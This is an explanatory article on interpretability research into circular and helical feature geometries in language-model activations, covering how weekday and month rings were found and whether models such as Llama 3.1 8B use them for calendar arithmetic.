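# Circles, helices and maps in language-model activations: how they were found, whether models use them, and what they mean for linear features

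## What is a feature manifold, and what does a projection show?

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. In the last few years, researchers have found that some concepts have a recognisable geometry in these lists. When the lists are projected onto two or three well-chosen dimensions, the days of the week fall on one ring and the months on another, whole numbers lie along a helix, and place names spread out into something like a map. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the insides of trained networks produce their outputs. Projection itself is older than today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites Elman, who in 1991 projected the internal states of a small network onto a few dimensions and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word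 by word.

A projection can reveal a shape without showing whether the model uses it. A ring of weekdays could be part of how a model works out that two days after Saturday is Monday, or it could be a by-product that no later step of the computation uses.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which process tokens in a stack of layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, alternate with MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately.

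At every position, the model holds one vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the starting code plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is this vector for one token at one layer. Small models have a few hundred numbers per vector, and large ones can have tens of thousands. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 4,096.

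The individual numbers in the list mean little by themselves. If the whole space were rotated and every layer's weights adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So a researcher has to choose which directions to examine, rather than look up a "weekday coordinate".

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. On the standard picture, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out as the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

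x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a well-known direction for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can use many more features than that. It can represent them in superposition, with directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored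 all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. It can be far smaller in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

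The plane in which the weekdays form a ring probably also contains traces of unrelated features.

### Seven days on a circle

A single direction works well for representing the presence of a bridge, which only varies from less to more, but it works less well for the day of the week. Suppose a model numbers the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and stores the number as a position along a line. Monday and Tuesday are then one step apart, but Sunday and Monday are six steps apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. Rescaling doesn't help, because Sunday and Monday stay at opposite ends of the line.

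We can place day k on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πk/7, with coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The straight-line distance between two days m places apart is then 2 sin(πm/7).

| Pair | Distance on the line | Distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 1 | 0.87 |
| Monday–Wednesday | 2 | 1.56 |
| Monday–Thursday | 3 | 1.95 |
| Monday–Friday | 4 | 1.95 |
| Monday–Saturday | 5 | 1.56 |
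| Monday–Sunday | 6 | 0.87 |

Every pair of neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, is now 2 sin(π/7), or about 0.87, apart. The circle is also convenient for arithmetic, because "two days later" is the same rotation, by 4π/7, from any starting day.

Inside a model, the ring needs two directions, u and v. It adds r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) to the activation, where the angle θ gives the day and r gives the strength. This is still a sum of vectors, and each day still has a direction that picks it out. A detector that points at Wednesday reads 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days. Whether the ring counts as "linear" depends on which of several competing definitions one uses.

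A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points correspond to the values of one concept. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values together with a distance between them. For days of the year numbered x and y, the distance is the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y|, so late December is close to early January. The paper then assumes a continuous one-to-one match between values and directions in activation space, so the two must have the same topology. A range of values with two ends gives an open curve, a cycle gives a closed loop, and a set of m separate values gives m separate points.

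If a model represents the seven weekdays and nothing in between, there are only seven points, and the researcher adds the circle through them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

The curve can also twist through more than two dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. The count is a single number, so the curve is one-dimensional, but it twists so much that the researchers needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. They explain the twisting as a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which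 would use more dimensions than necessary, and placing all the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

### Three ways to choose a projection

A projection keeps each point's coordinates along a few directions and discards the rest. A perpendicular projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so points that appear far apart are at least that far apart in the original space, but points that coincide in the projection may not be close. A helix viewed along its axis looks like a circle, and a circle viewed edge-on looks like a line segment. The shape a projection shows therefore depends heavily on which directions the researcher picks.

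**Principal component analysis (PCA)** uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. If weekday activations form a ring, PCA found it without being given the order of the days. But PCA only finds what varies most in the chosen prompts. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, wrote templates in which little besides the concept changes from one prompt to the next. If their weekday prompts had also switched between English and French, the leading components might have shown language instead. PCA also produces loops and arches from any data in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, so a neat curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

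What a projection shows also depends on which components are plotted. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) usually saw circles most clearly in the second and third components, because the first tracked the strength of the feature rather than its value. When Modell and colleagues added a third dimension to a two-dimensional view of weekdays and months in the model Mistral 7B, the rings turned out to rise and fall along it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against dismissing the components beyond the first few as noise, because they may be essential to keeping the points at the right distances.

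Many studies apply PCA to centroids, the average activations for each value, because averaging removes other differences between prompts. But a clean curve through the centroids does not show that activations for individual tokens lie near it, as *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) makes explicit.

**A linear probe** is a linear map fitted to predict a known label from an activation. The label can be a number, such as a latitude, or a position on a circle. For example, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to output cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day k of the week. A probe can find a concept that accounts for very little of the total variation, which PCA would miss. But the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for, and a good fit may come more from the probe's own training than from structure in the model.

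This danger is acute for weekdays, because seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear map with a constant shift can send them to any seven spots on a plane, including a perfect ring with the days in scrambled order. The scrambled ring would even hold up on new prompts, since each day's average activation would stay the same. Engels and colleagues limited this freedom by fitting their probe to only the top five principal components. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, describes a more general safeguard, Hewitt and Liang's control task. It trains the same probe on randomised labels and measures how much better the probe does on the real ones.

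**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few vectors at a time and only positive weights. The training uses ordinary text, without labels for any concept. One dictionary vector usually can't represent a ring, but a group of vectors can span the plane the ring lies in. Engels and colleagues grouped vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group alone, and ran PCA on the result. This removes much of the unrelated content, and nobody has to think of weekdays in advance, although someone still has to recognise them in the results. However, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often spread one curve over many vectors, some of which are redundant and some of which respond only to a short stretch of it, and that grouping by similar direction may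 not be enough to reassemble the curve.

### Readable, shaped, used

For each of these shapes, we can ask whether the concept can be read from the activations, whether the activations actually have that shape, and whether the model's output depends on it.

A good probe score shows only that a quantity can be read from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations with a linear probe whose R² (the share of variation it accounts for) was 0.985, even though the counts lie on a twisting curve. Similarly, a linear probe for the day number, 0 to 6, reaches an R² of about 0.66 when fitted to the two coordinates of the ideal weekday ring, even though the days lie on a perfect circle.

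How well a probe can read a feature from a model's activations doesn't show whether the model uses that feature there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from certain positions, but changing the activations there flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same kind of position, but changing the activations no longer affected the answer.

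To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. They have three main tools.

- **Ablation** removes information. Typically the researcher replaces the part of the activation inside a chosen subspace with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer distinguishes one day from another.
- **Activation patching** swaps information. The researcher replaces that same part with its value from another prompt, or with a constructed value, and checks whether the answer changes to match. On the ideal ring, turning Monday into Thursday means replacing the coordinates (1, 0) with (−0.90, 0.43).
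- **Steering** pushes the activation along a direction or a path. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude declared that it was the bridge.

On a curved shape, the route matters for steering. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no weekday lies. A path around the ring passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved route in Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a smooth curve through the concept centroids and moving activations along it.

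All of these tests can mislead. An ablation may have no effect because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a large effect because it damaged other features that share the subspace. The usual control is to repeat the test on random subspaces of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the character count and found that removing the count's subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, as one would expect if the model uses that subspace for line breaking. Even with this control, a chosen subspace may be inactive on ordinary text and still change the output when a researcher alters the activations within it.

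A shape found for one concept can also belong to a related one. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends on the product of the two last digits, so a shape that seems to represent one may really represent the other. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of addition and multiplication in three models. They treated each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing as one case. Without preprocessing, a probe could read the concept in 89% of cases. But of the 1,330 cases, across all preprocessing settings, that reached the test of whether the shape belonged to the concept itself, only 46 also had a well-supported shape that passed this test and affected the answer. Kumar and colleagues used strict thresholds and regard the count as conservative. Even so, the gap is too large to conclude from a probe score alone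 that a model computes with a shape.

Ablating a plane, or swapping one day's position in it for another's, tests whether the output depends on the plane, but not whether it depends on the circle. This limits much of the evidence about rings and helices, because a model that distinguished seven points but made no use of their order would pass the same tests. To test whether the model uses the curve, researchers have to compare movements along it with movements that leave it, or check whether a rotation that should add two days does so from every starting day.

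## How were the circles for days and months found?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by searching two language models for features that need more than one dimension. The models were Mistral 7B and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 768 numbers per activation. The researchers first defined a multi-dimensional feature statistically. They then sorted the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders into thousands of groups and recognised the days and months among the results.

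### A helix for positions

A curved shape had been found in GPT-2 a year earlier, though it did not represent a concept. GPT-2 encodes each token's position in the text by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding. There are 1,024 of these vectors, one for each possible position. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to the vectors and found that they formed a helix, even though a single direction would be enough to store a number from 0 to 1,023. In GPT-2 small, three components accounted for about 90% of the variation. Yedidia plotted nine versions of GPT-2 and saw a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL.

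Others had already noticed parts of the pattern. Individual entries of the position vectors trace something like a sine wave from one position to the next, and the similarity between two position vectors rises and falls periodically with the distance between them. A helix explains both observations. Yedidia left open why training produces a helix.

Engels and colleagues credit the helix in the position vectors as an earlier circular feature, but those vectors are fixed parameters that depend only on a token's position, not on what the text means. Engels and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. None of this earlier work concerned a concept that a language model had learned from ordinary text.

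### When is a feature really two-dimensional?

Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from two unrelated one-dimensional features, because a two-dimensional plot can show either.

They define a feature as a function f that assigns a point with one or more coordinates to each input in some subset of all inputs. A weekday feature, for example, would assign a point in a plane to each weekday token. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split its coordinates into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b), that meet at least one of two conditions:

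- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one group b is always zero. In symbols, p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where w is the first group's share of the points and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible.

Latitude and longitude are an example of a separable feature. Both are present whenever the text names a place, but if they are statistically independent, there is no reason to treat them as a single feature. Dog breed is an example of a mixture. A model could give each breed its own direction, and these directions would hardly ever be active together because a dog is usually of one breed.

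A circle cannot be split in either way. Its two coordinates are not independent, however the axes are rotated. On the unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 0.5, the other must be about 0.87 or −0.87. A straight line also crosses a circle at most twice, so any line contains only a negligible share of the points.

That last step assumes that the points fill the whole circle. If there are only seven exact points, a line through Monday and Tuesday already holds two sevenths of them, and the strict definition would class the weekday ring as a mixture. Real data are also noisy and never meet the conditions exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is

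S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. For a two-dimensional feature, they tried 1,000 angles. At each one they sorted the points into a 40 × 40 grid, computed the sum of p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] over the cells, and kept the smallest result. A score of zero means that some rotation makes the two coordinates independent.

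The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

with the maximum taken over all directions v and shifts c. In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is the equation of a line, so the index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band around any line. The number ε, which they set to 0.1, fixes the band's width relative to the typical distance of the points from the line.

An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. These are the scores for two synthetic features and for the weekday points from GPT-2:

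| Feature | S (bits) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ring | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic mixture | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 weekdays | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The weekdays fall between the two synthetic cases. Nearly half of their points fit into one thin band, whereas the fraction would be only 0.29 for seven exact and equally common points. The weekdays still scored better on both measures than most other groups in the search, so the evidence for the weekday ring is this comparison rather than the absolute scores.

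Both scores measure only how the points are distributed, so Engels and colleagues tested separately whether the model uses the feature. They also used the definition to restate the superposition hypothesis with small subspaces instead of single directions.

### Searching a dictionary for rings

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as D·ReLU(Ex). The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, E computes a weight for each of them, and ReLU sets negative weights to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty that grows with the number of active vectors. (In practice the penalty is a smoother function of the weights, because a raw count is hard to optimise.)

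An SAE with only two vectors for a ring can reach only the wedge between them, because the weights can't be negative, unless it also adds a constant offset. With the offset it can cover the whole ring, but almost every point then requires both vectors, and the penalty applies to both. An SAE with many vectors spread around the ring can rebuild each point from the few nearby.

Engels and colleagues trained tiny sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on points from a circle to see how they would represent it. An SAE with two vectors used both on every point and relied on the offset. In an SAE with ten vectors, the offset was almost zero, the vectors spread out around the circle, and only some were active for any one point. The sparsity part of the loss was about 1.27 with ten vectors, down from 1.93 with two.

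Vectors spread out like this form a chain. Ten evenly spaced vectors are 36° apart, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its neighbours, even though vectors on opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions. If we link every pair of vectors whose similarity exceeds some threshold and then follow the links, the whole ring ends up in one group. The search works as follows:

1. Sort the SAE's dictionary vectors into clusters by cosine similarity.
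2. For each cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activations and rebuild them using only that cluster's vectors. Skip any activation for which none of these vectors is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, then look at the plots or compute the two indices.

To test the procedure, they generated points in ten dimensions, each on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and trained an SAE with 64 vectors on them. When set to find two clusters, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

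For GPT-2, they took an existing SAE for layer 7, sorted its roughly 25,000 vectors into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about 500 by eye. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 vectors each. That was too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. At layer 8 this left about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. The weekday cluster stayed intact under moderate changes to the similarity threshold, but setting it too low merged nearly everything into one cluster, and setting it too high split the weekday cluster.

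### What turned up

In GPT-2, three clusters produced circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the search also found circles for days and months.

The points were in calendar order, although neither the SAE nor PCA was given any information about the calendar. Seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and twelve points in about 20 million. So even a researcher who tries several pairs of components is unlikely to find the days in calendar order by luck, and has practically no chance of finding the months that way.

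On Mistral's rings, tokens about the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. Engels and colleagues later checked whether phrases for times early or late in the day also fall between neighbouring weekdays.

The rings were usually clearest in the second and third components, since the first mostly tracked the feature's strength. A stronger weekday feature also lies further from the centre of the ring, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle. We can write a point on it as

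r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v + h · w)

where θ gives the day, r gives the strength, u and v span the plane of the ring, w is the cone's axis, and h sets how steep the cone is. Each day then occupies a ray that starts at the tip.

The cone complicates the argument for why an SAE should spread many vectors around a ring. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) revisited the toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud also co-authored the original paper). When all the points were the same distance from the centre, adding vectors kept lowering an SAE's loss slightly, up to several dozen vectors. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped covering the ring with more and more vectors, and the loss levelled off early. Real rings vary in strength similarly, so SAEs may use fewer vectors for them than the original argument suggests.

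For weekdays this may not matter much, because one vector per day would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues found SAE vectors in Llama 3.1 8B that respond selectively to single days. The directions of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 on a flat ring and a higher one on a cone. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore link them.

### How much depended on the view?

Engels and colleagues looked at the first four principal components of each cluster and published the pair that showed a circle most clearly. For GPT-2's days and months, they were the second and third components, but for years they were the third and fourth.

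The choice of view mattered most for the years. Modell and colleagues took the same GPT-2 activations, scaled them all to the same length and plotted them in three dimensions, where they formed a single bending curve. They then measured each point's distance from 1900 along the curve by stepping between near neighbours. The resulting order matched the true order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99. They model the years as an interval, which makes more sense than a circle because years don't normally wrap around from 1999 to 1900.

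The evidence for the weekday ring has held up better. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the circular arrangement again in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, although they argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that it consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous circle. To check the order without choosing any components, they averaged the activations for each day and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full activation space. The route followed calendar order in every case.

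Which components contain the ring depends on what else varies in the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave both a clock time and a day, the ring again lay in the second and third components, but the first now mostly tracked the clock time. When Engels and colleagues used calendar-arithmetic prompts, the ring lay in the first two components at many layers.

Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three GPT-2 clusters by hand when they reported the scores, but the two indices still offer a check on their visual judgement. They averaged each index over several pairs of neighbouring components and ranked all 1,000 clusters by (1 − M) × S. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A second way of combining the indices put the days 8th and the years 12th, but the months only 105th. Someone using only the scores would therefore have found the days and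 years quickly, but might have missed the months.

### Why so few shapes?

Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,500 clusters in two models and found only a handful of shapes they could interpret. In Mistral 7B, they found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They say they don't know why. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have missed some features, or there may not be many to find.

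There is now some evidence that the clustering was part of the problem. Bhalla and colleagues took three SAE vectors each for days, colours and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared five ways of measuring which vectors belong together. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups. Measures based on which vectors are active together worked much better. Two vectors that cover different parts of the same curve may point in different directions, and clustering by cosine similarity will then put them in different clusters.

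*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, proposed grouping vectors either by direction or by how much the sets of tokens that activate them overlap. The published version used only direction, though its appendix suggests that combining the two would probably work much better. Later automatic searches have used joint activity, so the short list from 2024 is weak evidence that such shapes are rare.

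## Do models do calendar arithmetic with these circles?

A model that represents the days on a ring could answer "two days after Saturday" by starting at Saturday and turning two sevenths of the way round. When Engels and colleagues moved a day or month to a different place on its ring in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers shifted towards the correct answers for the new day or month. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, first adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a day or month. The two results are compatible, because the model can use the ring to identify the day or month in the question without using it for the addition.

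### Moving a day around its ring

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and one to seven days ahead give 49 weekday prompts, and the same scheme gives 144 prompts for months. They counted the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer. (A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.)

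| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does about as well as guessing, so having a ring is not enough to calculate with it. The other two models can do the task in calendar form, but their accuracy was trivial on the same kind of problem written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

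The intervention acts on the token for the starting day. For "two days from Monday", moving the start to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. At each layer, the procedure was:

1. Reduce the activations at the starting day's token to their top five principal components, and fit a linear probe from these to the days' positions on an ideal ring.
2. Set the ring coordinates to the ideal position of the new day. This position comes from the formula for the circle, not from another prompt's activation.
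3. Replace everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts, because the rest may contain a second copy of the original day.

Engels and colleagues tried every alternative starting day or month for every prompt, a total of 294 replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, setting the two ring coordinates shifted the logits almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. The two effects were closest in size for weekdays. The effect of setting the coordinates faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the last token of the prompt.

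The ring replacement also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still carry information about the original day.

The probe had used the day labels to choose its plane, so the researchers repeated the test in Mistral 7B with the plane that their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found without labels. They still used labels to place the days within that plane. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer had the higher logit. At layer 8, the average was −2.58 with the probe and −2.01 with the SAE plane. When they applied the same layer-8 directions at layer 6, the probe no longer worked (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. The SAE plane therefore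 seems less specific to one layer.

Finally, they placed the activation at points across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre between 0 and 2, where the ring has radius 1. In Mistral 7B, the answer followed the angle. This is consistent with later layers reading an angle, but also with seven separate detectors, each pointing at one day, since these would divide the plane into wedges too.

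### What a patch on the day token leaves open

All of these interventions change the starting day before the model has combined it with the number of days. Changing Monday to Thursday would change the answer under any method of calculation, including one that looks up the day's number in a table, adds the number of days, and takes the remainder after dividing by seven. The experiments show that the ring position can determine which day the later layers use, but they don't show that those layers add by rotating.

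Engels and colleagues also looked for a ring of answers. By patching individual layers, they traced the calculation to MLP layers at the last token, where the top two principal components showed no such ring. A very clear ring appeared in Mistral 7B's layer 25 after they subtracted everything that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could predict. They suggested that the models might use a trigonometric method like those found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. But the ring could equally be how the model stores an answer it has already worked out in some other way.

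### Following the sum through Llama 3.1 8B

According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and converting 14 into February. To locate each quantity, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by trial and error.

Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If some subspace contains only the starting month, then copying its contents from the second prompt into the first should turn the question into "two months after October", and the model should answer December. DAS looks for a subspace where such swaps work. The researcher chooses a layer, a token, a quantity such as the starting month, and a number of dimensions k. Training then adjusts k perpendicular directions until swaps along them give the predicted answers as reliably as possible,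 while the model's own weights stay fixed. The swap is

h_new = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

where h is the activation to be changed, h′ is the activation from the other prompt, and the columns of R are the k directions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs for which the model then gives the predicted answer.

Feucht and colleagues searched separately for subspaces for the starting value, the offset (the number of months, days or hours to add) and the answer. They tested months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, the starting value and the offset each had a subspace with an IIA between 93% and 99% in all three calendar tasks. Right after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month had fallen by about 80 points, and the answer now had its own subspace, with an IIA of 85% for months, 98% for weekdays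 and 94% for hours. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

These scores locate the information but don't establish its shape. The weekday subspaces had eight dimensions, and six are enough to hold seven days in any arrangement. The test pairs were also mostly new combinations of prompts that DAS had already seen. Feucht and colleagues drew both the training and test pairs at random from the prompts that the model answers correctly, and there were only 98 weekday prompts to begin with.

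Feucht and colleagues looked for rings by training circular probes on the top five principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done. They found the ring across the layers at the starting day's token, but they could not reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. If the model had rotated a day around the weekday ring to get the answer, we would expect a ring at layer 18.

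This absence is weak evidence on its own. In Mistral 7B, the ring of answers appeared in the top principal components only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the inputs, so a probe limited to five components could also miss a ring at layer 18. Swapping activations between calendar questions and plain sums gives much stronger evidence.

### Turning 6 + 8 into February

If the model computes 14 on its way to February, then the 14 from "6+8=" should also lead it to February. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on the plain sum and copied the answer subspaces at layer 18 into a question about months. They predicted that the model would answer February, whatever the question was. For months, such predictions were correct about as often as the model answers equivalent month questions correctly without intervention. Across the three calendar tasks, the success rate was at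 least 40%.

The swap also worked in the other direction. Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to make the model output 14. More than 60% of such swaps from month questions gave the predicted sum, if we count answers like 114 instead of 14, an odd side effect of the swap. The swap never made the model output a month.

Questions with the same answer but different sums best distinguish the two hypotheses. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, so they share a point on a ring of twelve months. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the activations for these sums into plain addition problems, the model gave different numbers. So the activation at layer 18 still contains the total from before the model wraps it around the year, which a position on the month ring could not contain.

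The same technique can show where a wrong answer comes from. The researchers took activations from month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and copied them into plain sums. In 63% of these swaps, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example), so on those questions it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

The case for ordinary addition is weaker for weekdays than for months and hours, although the ring replacement of Engels and colleagues worked best for weekdays. The weekday swaps followed a consistent pattern only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand why. For one later experiment, they had to count Saturday as 0. The two numberings partly agree, because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the model seems to ignore the tens digit for weekdays.

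### Small circles for ordinary numbers

Layer 18 does contain circles for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained pairs of linear probes, which they call Fourier probes, on plain addition problems to output sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum and T is a chosen period. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a decimal number system.

For the sum 14, the period-2 probe gives the even position, the period-5 probe points four fifths of the way round its circle, and the period-10 probe points four tenths of the way round. The period-10 circle therefore gives the last digit. It can't distinguish 14 from 4, but the period-20 circle can. Feucht and colleagues applied the same probes to calendar questions without retraining them and again found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. A calculation on the circles for weekdays, months and hours would have used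 periods 7, 12 and 24.

The researchers then used these circles to steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so turning each circle to its position for 6 should produce June. On average, the answers shifted to the intended targets, but only when the researchers set the points on the circles at ten times their normal distance from the centre. Results also varied greatly between questions. Steering largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". The need for such a large change means that these circles do not fully control the answer at their normal size. The change also takes the activations far outside their usual range, so this experiment alone is poor evidence about how the model normally adds.

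Evidence from individual neurons avoids that problem. Feucht and colleagues searched layer 18's MLP for neurons whose output points mostly into the answer subspace for plain sums, and found 28, about 0.2% of the total. When they repeated the search for months, weekdays and hours, they found only neurons from the same 28, plus one extra for hours. They then zeroed either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. The table gives accuracy on ordinary questions, with offsets of up to one full cycle for the calendar tasks.

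| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

So a few shared neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to all four tasks, though the model keeps some ability without them. The model also did worse without them on reworded versions of the calendar questions.

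The neurons fall into groups with different periods. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28, at least for questions about hours, one reading mostly follows the starting value and the other mostly follows the offset. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one reading responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron's output pushes the activation in a fixed direction on the period-5 circle. The combined push from all the neurons in a group points roughly to the sum's position on that group's circle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and when the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours.

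### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Much of this evidence comes from changing activations inside a chosen subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such changes can affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Suppose two prompts differ along one direction that no later part of the model uses, and have the same value along a second direction that can affect the output. Neither direction explains why the model answers the two prompts differently, but patching along the diagonal between the two directions can still change the output. If the prompts differ by Δ along the unused direction, the patch adds Δ/2 along each direction, including the one that affects the output.

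Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2, using sentences where John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

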